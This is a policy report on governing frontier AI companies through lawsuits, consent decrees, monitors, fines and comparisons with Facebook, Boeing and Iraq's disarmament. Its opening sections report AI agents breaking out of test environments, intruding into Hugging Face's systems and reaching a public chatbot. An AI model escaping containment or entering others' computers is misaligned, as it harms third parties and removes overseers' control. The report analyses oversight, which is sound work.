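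Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK notes that the 80 are cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might be a break-in at another company or something much smaller. In September, for example, OpenAI paused training after an agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in its closed environment. Until the details of the 80 cases come out, the count is better evidence of weak containment than of how much damage the agents did.

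Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. According to his complaint, quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company answered his subpoenas with only a little material that was already public, some "self-serving blog posts" and several dozen redacted messages to outsiders. He alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, too.

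OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He pointed to the company's strengthened safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published.

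No court has tested these allegations, but OpenAI has admitted to the intrusion and to not monitoring its agents in ways its researchers considered important. The disputed questions are whether the company should have foreseen the attack and whether its conduct broke the law.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, the return of money it acquired unfairly, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant.

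The size of the penalties depends on what a judge counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control at $2,500 each would cost $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a judge could instead count misleading statements, or the people who received them. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after counting about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million.

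The two claims might also lead to different orders. If Bonta proves only that OpenAI misled people, the natural remedy is an order to stop misleading them, which OpenAI could obey by promising less. A court could more easily justify an order about how OpenAI tests its models if he proved that the testing itself was unlawful or a nuisance. That second argument is legally less certain. California courts held former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids because it thought nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's agents entered other people's computers without permission, which looks more like a traditional nuisance than selling a product does.

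### Suits to stop frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The injunction would also ban work on AI designed to keep improving itself without human oversight (Legal Reader, *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*).

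The plaintiffs also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants' own warnings. They cite a November 10 securities filing in which Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

The nonprofits seek a broader remedy than California does. Bonta would let OpenAI keep building better models if it tested them more safely, while the nonprofits want development to stop however carefully it is done, because they argue that nobody has a reliable way to control the resulting systems. Their injunction would also cover five companies instead of one, although it would leave out Microsoft, Nvidia and every Chinese developer.

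| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Main restriction sought on development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | OpenAI | Monitoring systems and secure test environments |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | Five frontier developers | No model more capable than the developer's current best |
| Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
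| Eight states, in separate suits | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values |

On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion that would require an independent third party to approve new OpenAI models for as long as his case over harm to ChatGPT users lasted. He had begun the case in June. When he filed the motion, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

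Uthmeier may have trouble controlling work done in California. The Florida statute behind his motion allows statewide injunctions, and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* doubts that such an order would apply outside Florida. Bonta doesn't have this problem with OpenAI, which is headquartered in San Francisco.

The nonprofits face a different obstacle, because since 2004 private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general need not do. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reported that the nonprofits argue they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the dangers of AI. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so theirs has a reasonable chance. But it would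 only establish their right to sue, and they would still have to persuade a judge to stop much of an industry's research because of harm that has mostly not happened yet.

### Facebook's two privacy orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has supervised Facebook under two successive orders. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of repeatedly telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it or making it public. The parties settled, and the first order became final in 2012.

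The FTC's order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years for 20 years. The company paid nothing, because the FTC generally could not fine a first offender for deception. The main deterrent was that the FTC could seek penalties if Facebook broke the order.

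PwC, the accounting firm that did the assessments, found in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of what turned out to be as many as 87 million users. Most of them had never installed the quiz app that collected the data, but Facebook let apps gather information about a user's friends as well. Facebook had known about the transfer to Cambridge Analytica since December 2015, which was within the period PwC assessed.

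The FTC concluded that Facebook had begun breaking the order almost at once. Four months after the order became final, Facebook's main privacy page no longer carried a notice warning users about apps obtaining data through their friends. Facebook had removed it even though the sharing continued.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty the FTC had imposed. The new terms, which took effect in 2020, tightened the weak supervision. The FTC has to approve the assessor, who may not rely primarily on what managers say. An independent committee of the board oversees privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has to certify compliance every quarter and could face criminal penalties for a false certification.

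The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, argued that it left intact Facebook's business model and its incentive to collect as much data as possible. Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty came out, which suggests that investors were not very worried.

The second assessor was more critical than the first. In 2023 the FTC reported that this assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The agency proposed stricter terms, including a ban on profiting from the data of users under 18, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, challenged the proceedings in court. It is hard to tell from this whether privacy at Facebook had improved. But the second assessor reported weaknesses that the FTC could act on, which had not happened under the first order.

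### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aircraft safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by misleading it about that software.

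In January 2021 Boeing and US prosecutors signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a criminal charge but promise to drop it after a set period if the company keeps to the terms. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. It also had to strengthen its fraud-prevention programme for three years.

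Prosecutors did not require an outside monitor because they believed that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Boeing reported to the Justice Department on its own progress.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce an adequate compliance programme.

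The blowout was separate from the breach. The agreement was about deceiving regulators, while the missing bolts were a manufacturing failure that could have happened even if Boeing had kept every term. The FAA responded to the manufacturing failure by grounding similar aircraft within a day and, later that month, stopping Boeing from increasing production of the MAX.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a further fine, spend at least $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to a provision on diversity in choosing the monitor and to how little say the court would have in the monitor's selection and work.

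After that, the terms became weaker. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department offered to drop the charge. Boeing would pay another $444.5 million to the families and keep the spending on safety, but would hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said he disagreed with the decision and thought the agreement did too little to protect passengers, but he did not believe he had the power to refuse.

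Boeing paid large sums but never had the monitor that prosecutors had come to think it needed. The reasons were specific to criminal settlements, in which prosecutors decide whether to continue a case and a judge can do little to make them continue it. If Bonta obtained a civil consent decree against OpenAI, the judge would have more control, because changing or ending the decree would require the court's approval.

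### What researchers know about monitors

In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett reported that only about a quarter of federal deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2012 required a monitor. In about two-thirds of the cases, prosecutors charged no individual employee. The only person they charged over Boeing's 737 MAX was a former test pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Garrett's figures suggest that monitors are less common than news coverage implies, but they do not establish whether monitors work.

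In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether these agreements reduced corporate crime. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. Without a comparison group, that figure does not show whether the agreements help, do nothing or make matters worse.

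Even comparing companies with and without monitors could mislead. Prosecutors are supposed to appoint monitors where a company's own controls look weakest, so monitored companies might reoffend more often even if every monitor did an excellent job. A useful study would need to compare companies with similar records, some of which had monitors and some of which didn't for an unrelated reason, such as a change in department policy.

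Secrecy makes this harder to study. The bank HSBC had a monitor under a 2012 agreement over money laundering. A customer asked to see one of the monitor's reports, and a trial judge ordered the release of a redacted version. An appeals court reversed the order in 2017, ruling that the report was not a court document because the judge had no role in supervising the agreement.

Companies and prosecutors have a reasonable argument for confidentiality. Employees may speak more openly to a monitor who won't publish what they say. A report on a bank's defences could also help criminals get around them, and a report on how OpenAI contains its agents would carry the same risk. Law professor Veronica Root Martinez nevertheless argued in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) that the public should learn more about how monitorships turn out. A monitor could publish a summary of whether the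 company met each requirement and give the technical details only to the court. Monitors of American police departments under consent decrees already publish regular reports.

### Governing an industry through one defendant

The best argument for lawsuits is that they are available now. Bonta filed his complaint 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models by then. But a complaint alone doesn't restrict anyone, and a lawsuit imposes rules quickly only if a judge grants a preliminary injunction or the company settles early. The FTC reached its second settlement with Facebook 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica revelations, and Boeing reached its first agreement almost two years after the second crash.

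Lawsuits can also produce more detailed rules than most statutes. A judge can hear how a particular test went wrong and order specific changes, while a legislature has to write rules for companies it has never examined. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could provide a fuller account of what happened. But a settlement before trial might keep much of that evidence private, so the state may have to choose between a quick order and a full public record.

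OpenAI's complaint of unequal treatment has some merit. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed intrusions by their own models, and an order against OpenAI would leave those companies free to test as before. If the order slowed OpenAI, some of its customers might move to a competitor with the same problem. Bonta could answer that he has to start somewhere and that OpenAI's known incidents are unusually serious. He said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap.

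An order against one company can influence others informally. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that lawyers study the Federal Trade Commission's settlements closely and advise other companies to follow them. Something similar could happen with AI testing if California obtained a detailed decree against one developer. But other developers would have had no chance to argue about the decree's terms, and could ignore those terms without being in contempt of court.

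Suing the company about which most is known can also discourage disclosure. Bonta and Uthmeier both drew on OpenAI's own disclosures. In September the company adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", which its lawyers may now regret. The law requires developers to report some serious incidents, but each lawsuit built on voluntary disclosures gives them a reason to say less about the others. A judge could reduce this problem by imposing smaller penalties for incidents that a company reported promptly.

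Judges' limited expertise is a more serious objection to some remedies than to others. In a 2025 case, a Hawaii resident sought to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it was safe. According to the plaintiff's account in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. That argument is fairly weak against Bonta's suit, because courts routinely decide whether a company took reasonable precautions. Courts can also appoint specialists. The 2002 judgment settling the federal antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code.

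Experts would be less help with the freeze that Public Citizen wants. A judge would have to decide whether a new model was "more capable" than an old one, even though the new one might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking. Each company's limit would be its own best model, so the order would also preserve the leaders' advantage and stop Meta, for example, from catching up with OpenAI. Whether stopping development justifies this depends on how dangerous the next models are and on what developers abroad would do in the meantime. A trial about business practices in California is poorly suited to answering either question.

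## How governing a company differs from governing a state

If a California judge orders OpenAI to change how it tests its models, OpenAI can appeal, but it cannot reject the court's authority, as governments often can with an international court. Yet researchers developed many of the main ideas about imposed rules, including the term "imposed regime", by studying governments.

### Why governments mostly keep their treaties

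*On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) starts from the view that governments generally keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, so they usually have little reason to break them. Once a treaty is in force, following it takes less work than recalculating the costs and benefits for every decision. Officials also tend to feel obliged to keep their country's promises.

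According to what scholars call the managerial school, most violations by governments are not deliberate. The text may be ambiguous, or a government may lack the money, expertise, time or control over its own industries to do what it promised. On this view, other governments should clarify the rule and help the violator follow it, because threats would achieve little.

Chayes and Chayes assumed that governments generally comply, and used that assumption to guide research. They did not claim to have shown it, because they thought nobody could measure the overall level of compliance. Other scholars similarly start from the assumption that governments cheat whenever it benefits them.

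Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that governments mostly complied with treaties despite little enforcement, but disputed the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and most treaties require only a small change from what those governments would have done anyway. Nearly every driver would obey a speed limit of 120 miles per hour, but that doesn't mean they would obey a limit of 30 without police.

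Downs and his co-authors call the size of the change a treaty requires the "depth" of cooperation. The deeper a treaty is, the more a government can gain by cheating, and the more enforcement the treaty needs. In one set of environmental treaties, the correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, so governments seem to add enforcement when they ask more of each other, though this doesn't prove that the enforcement works.

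The evidence from individual treaties is mixed. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution does not fit the managerial view well, because its text was clear, governments had enough time, and those with more political capacity were no more likely to comply. The Montreal Protocol fits better. In the mid-1990s Russia and several other former communist countries admitted that they could not phase out ozone-depleting chemicals on time, and international funds helped them convert their factories. But the other parties also used some enforcement, by restricting Russia's exports of those chemicals.

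The objection about depth applies directly to AI companies. A developer that writes its own safety framework, as SB 53 allows, could have a perfect compliance record without changing anything.

### Weapons inspections in Iraq

Iraq after 1991 is a harder test, because its government had not chosen the rules and they were far-reaching. In April 1991, weeks after a US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency would supervise the work. The Council kept its trade sanctions, including a ban on buying Iraqi oil, until Iraq had disarmed. Saddam Hussein's government accepted within days.

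The inspectors in Iraq had far more access than any arms control treaty had provided. They could visit any site without notice, take away documents and photograph the country from American spy planes. Iraqi officials still hid a great deal. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September officials kept a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they had found papers on the nuclear programme.

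Iraq denied ever having an offensive biological weapons programme until July 1995. It admitted filling bombs and warheads only the next month, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

Meanwhile, support for enforcement weakened on the UN Security Council. The sanctions were causing severe hardship for ordinary Iraqis, and France, Russia and China wanted to trade with Iraq again. In October 1997 all three abstained when the Council threatened to restrict travel by Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections. The United States had already undermined the bargain that March, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that the sanctions should end once Iraq had disarmed. This left Saddam with less reason to cooperate. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not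 return for almost four years.

Iraq's compliance was poor, but the inspection regime was surprisingly effective. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found only old, abandoned chemical munitions. They concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Because Iraq had destroyed these weapons secretly and kept few records, it could not prove that they were gone, and governments that already distrusted Saddam assumed that he still had them.

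After its defeat in the First World War, Germany behaved as Iraq did. Allied inspectors supervised its disarmament until 1927, while German officers hid weapons and trained in the Soviet Union. When Hitler openly rearmed in 1935, the Allies did little about it.

### What authorities can do to a company

The Security Council had to maintain support among its 15 member governments, five of which held a veto, to take any new step against Iraq. A company is subject to a government that already has police, courts and tax collectors. That government can send inspectors into the company's offices, whereas Iraq accepted the Council's inspectors only after losing a war.

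Courts can also settle what a disputed rule means. The United States walked out of an International Court of Justice case over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, lost in 1986, and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A company that walked out of a trial would lose by default, and the court could then take what the company owed from its bank account, whereas foreign courts generally cannot seize a government's property. Iraq did pay $52.4 billion in compensation for invading Kuwait in 1990, but the money came from oil revenue that the UN could divert, and the last payment was in 2022.

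The sanctions on Iraq hurt the population much more than they hurt Saddam Hussein. When a company breaks the law, prosecutors can charge the manager who made the decision. In 2015 a judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years in prison for knowingly shipping food contaminated with salmonella. Such sentences are rare, and Garrett's figures on corporate settlements suggest that prosecutors often charge no individuals. Even so, a small chance of prison may worry an executive more than a fine that the company would pay.

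Insiders are important sources of evidence in both settings, but they take very different risks. Hussein Kamel went back to Iraq in February 1996, and his own relatives killed him within days. An AI researcher who reports a danger may lose a job or a career, although SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks. Evidence is still hard to get. *A Very Special Regulatory Milestone* (Laufer, 2018) argues that American officials encouraged companies to police themselves partly because officials could hardly obtain evidence of corporate wrongdoing on their own. By then, corporate spending on compliance was approaching cities' spending on police.

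Most owners want profit, so a government can put pressure on a company by threatening its profits. Saddam gave up years of oil income, and few company boards would last long if they did the same. But owners' influence varies. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its new shareholders have little control. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* reports that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share, while an independent trust elects most of the board. This structure may make it easier for managers to put safety ahead of profit, but it also protects them from shareholders angry about a fine.

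### Moving, selling and closing down

A company can leave a country whose rules it dislikes, but leaving helps only if it can do without its customers there. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China in 2017, moved between countries and for years said that it had no headquarters. But it still wanted American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking US anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in 2025, so the effect of personal liability can depend on who is in office.

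Frontier developers would find it harder to leave than Binance did. They need enormous data centres, chips whose export the US government controls and researchers who might refuse to move. Governments can also regulate companies based on where they sell rather than where they are headquartered. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market. A company may gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving, especially when it is dealing with a single state that fears losing tax revenue.

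When someone buys a whole company, its legal obligations normally come with it. Bayer bought the agrochemical firm Monsanto in 2018 and two years later agreed to pay more than $10 billion, mostly to settle claims that Monsanto's weedkiller had caused cancer. But the obligations normally stay with the original company if another firm only hires its staff. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models without buying the company. If Inflection had been under a consent decree, the decree would have stayed with Inflection after most of its researchers left. A judge can write an order to cover a company's successors, but might not be able to extend it to a competitor that had only hired the staff.

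Companies can also close. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice over its client Enron, and about 28,000 people in the United States had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction three years later. Officials who remember that case may hesitate to impose a penalty that could destroy a large employer.

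Closing an AI developer would not destroy its models. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it sold its customers' DNA data as an asset, over the objections of many states. Creditors of a bankrupt AI developer might likewise want to sell its model weights to the highest bidder. Unless a law or court order prevented it, the weights could go to a buyer less careful than the original company.

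### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

An American company can sue a government that tries to control it, as Anthropic did in March 2026, whereas Iraq had no court in which to challenge the Security Council. Anthropic's dispute was unusual because the government wanted fewer restrictions on an AI model, but it shows how much a lawsuit can protect a company.

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US military since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era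 law, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the same day that defence contractors could do no business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one of the statutes lets an excluded company petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

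| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the statute | An adversary | Any person |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: largely for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

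Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond before acting. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining claim was that officials could not trust Anthropic, which they had based largely on the company's statements to the press.

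The appeals court in Washington considered the other, broader statute, which covers the risk that any person might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under the statute.

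Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for use against an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Her concern also matters for safety rules, because a law could in principle require a developer to keep the safeguards it has promised while an official treats those safeguards as a security risk.

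Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the court to refuse on November 18. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. For now, contractors have to keep Claude out of their work for the department, though the Washington ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

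The result is less favourable to Anthropic than one win and one loss might suggest because, in the words of Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government "only had to win once". But the San Francisco case stopped the much wider ban within a month. Congress could also protect companies. A version of the next defence spending bill before Congress in July would have barred the Pentagon from designating a domestic company merely because it had declined contract terms.

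Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. In April the Washington court described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic still had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to a CNBC article quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). It could afford to refuse the Pentagon and keep litigating, whereas a start-up with one large government contract might have given in before a judge read its complaint.

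### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Rival governments can agree to limit something that each would otherwise feel forced to build. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and nobody could sue them for it. Rival companies that made a similar agreement about their products could be breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output.

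On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

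The subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough to get an antitrust case past its first stage, and companies have long had the right to lobby jointly for new laws. Public calls by several executives for everyone to slow down look much more like lobbying than like a cartel, especially if none of their companies slows down. Private promises by each company to delay its next model would be far riskier.

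Such a promise might be illegal even if it is well-intentioned. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Court said that Congress, not the engineers, had to decide whether competition was bad for safety. It is sensible to be strict about this because companies can also agree to go slowly on safety itself. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it.

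Congress could create an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Officials used this provision to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption for AI, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

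An imposed rule avoids most of the antitrust risk of an agreement between companies. If a federal statute required every developer to pause before releasing a model above some level of capability, each company could comply without an agreement with its rivals. So antitrust law gives even a developer that wants to slow down a reason to prefer regulation to a private pact. Governments have no equivalent solution, because no higher authority can order them all to slow down at once.

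### When a fine outweighs the gain

In a 1968 article, the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice that people make by comparing what they expect to gain and lose. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a company if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability that the company will have to pay, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. A fine of $10 million with a 10% chance of payment is worth $1 million to a company that cares only about averages, so it will not prevent a violation that earns $2 million.

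Consider a proposal to fine developers $1 million per violation per day. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. Suppose a developer with the same revenue must spend 30 days on an outside safety test before releasing a new model. Suppose also that skipping the test and releasing the model early would raise its income, after costs, by an amount equal to 5% of its revenue, or about $9.2 million a day. The developer would gain $277 million over the 30 days, and its fine would be $30 million if officials counted one violation and were certain to collect.

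The company would therefore come out $247 million ahead even if it were certain to pay the fine. If it had a 50% chance of paying, the expected fine would be $15 million. The table shows how large the daily fine would need to be to cancel the gain.

| Probability of having to pay (assumed) | Daily fine that cancels the gain | Share of daily revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $9.2 million | 5% |
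| 50% | $18.5 million | 10% |
| 25% | $37 million | 20% |
| 10% | $92 million | 50% |

The AI Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day would outweigh the company's $277 million gain if the company had at least about a 46% chance of paying it. But that penalty is for defying a shutdown order, which officials would notice much more easily than a skipped test. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion if its annual revenue were four times its third-quarter revenue. A fine of that size would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it were above 14%.

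A fine of $1 million a day would easily deter a company from withholding an incident report if doing so saved only a few days of staff time. Deterrence also depends heavily on how officials count violations. If they treated each of ten missing tests as a separate violation, the daily fine would be $10 million. That is slightly more than the company would gain from skipping the tests, so the fine would deter it only if it was almost sure to pay.

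The 5% is the least certain part of the calculation. A developer might gain much less from an early release, or it might win customers who stay for years. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so current profit is a poor guide to what the company and its investors hope to gain. Even the largest realistic fine may not deter a chief executive who believes the first company to reach some capability will dominate the market. Unlike a fine, an order to take the model off sale would remove the gain itself.

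### Harm larger than the company

Becker's condition assumes that the company can pay. However large the fine or damages, a company can lose no more than the value of everything it owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it owes more than that.

A developer worth $200 billion might consider a release with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion. But the company can lose no more than its $200 billion, so its own expected cost is only $2 billion, even if a court would certainly hold it responsible. If it expected to earn $5 billion from the release, it would have a financial reason to go ahead, even though the expected harm to society is four times that amount.

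Limited liability weakens the incentive further, because shareholders can lose what they invested but not their other assets. A company close to failing has even less to lose. If it will go bankrupt next year without a successful model, a fine that would bankrupt it this year hardly deters it.

Some companies have tried to separate their liabilities from their money. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved tens of thousands of claims over its talc products into a new subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. Courts rejected this plan and two later versions, so the method is unreliable, but it delayed the claimants for years. Bankruptcy is less useful against a safety order because, under American law, it generally pauses private lawsuits but does not stop a government from enforcing health and safety rules.

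Nuclear companies, like AI companies, could cause more damage than they can pay for. After the Fukushima accident, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, could not cover the costs of compensation and clean-up, and the Japanese government took control of it in 2012. In the United States, Congress has required nuclear operators to carry insurance and capped their liability since 1957, while federal regulators decide whether a reactor may run. When a company could never pay for the worst accident, a government has to rely mainly on rules that apply before one happens. The threat of prison can also help, because managers still have something to lose when their company doesn't. But that threat depends on working courts, and the most worried AI researchers have in mind a catastrophe that would leave none.

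### Companies that governments need

A government has less power over a company it depends on. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Days later he designated the company a security risk, but his department kept negotiating a contract with it. By August the government was discussing the use of Mythos in several sensitive areas. Judge Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that they could not easily do without Anthropic, even though Hegseth had said he had many other suppliers.

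A government's dependence on an AI developer for military work gives the developer bargaining power somewhat like that of a small state with a valuable port. Officials may avoid a penalty that would interrupt the work, and they may defend the company against regulators elsewhere. Boeing, a major defence contractor, was never convicted over the 737 MAX. The Justice Department would have had to consider how a conviction would affect a company that builds fighter jets and tankers, though Boeing's military work may have had little to do with the outcome.

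Governments and AI companies depend on each other. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct a company's production, a power no country has over an independent state in peacetime. In the extreme case, Congress could authorise the government to take over a developer entirely. The government would then have to regulate itself, and courts usually defer to the executive on military matters.

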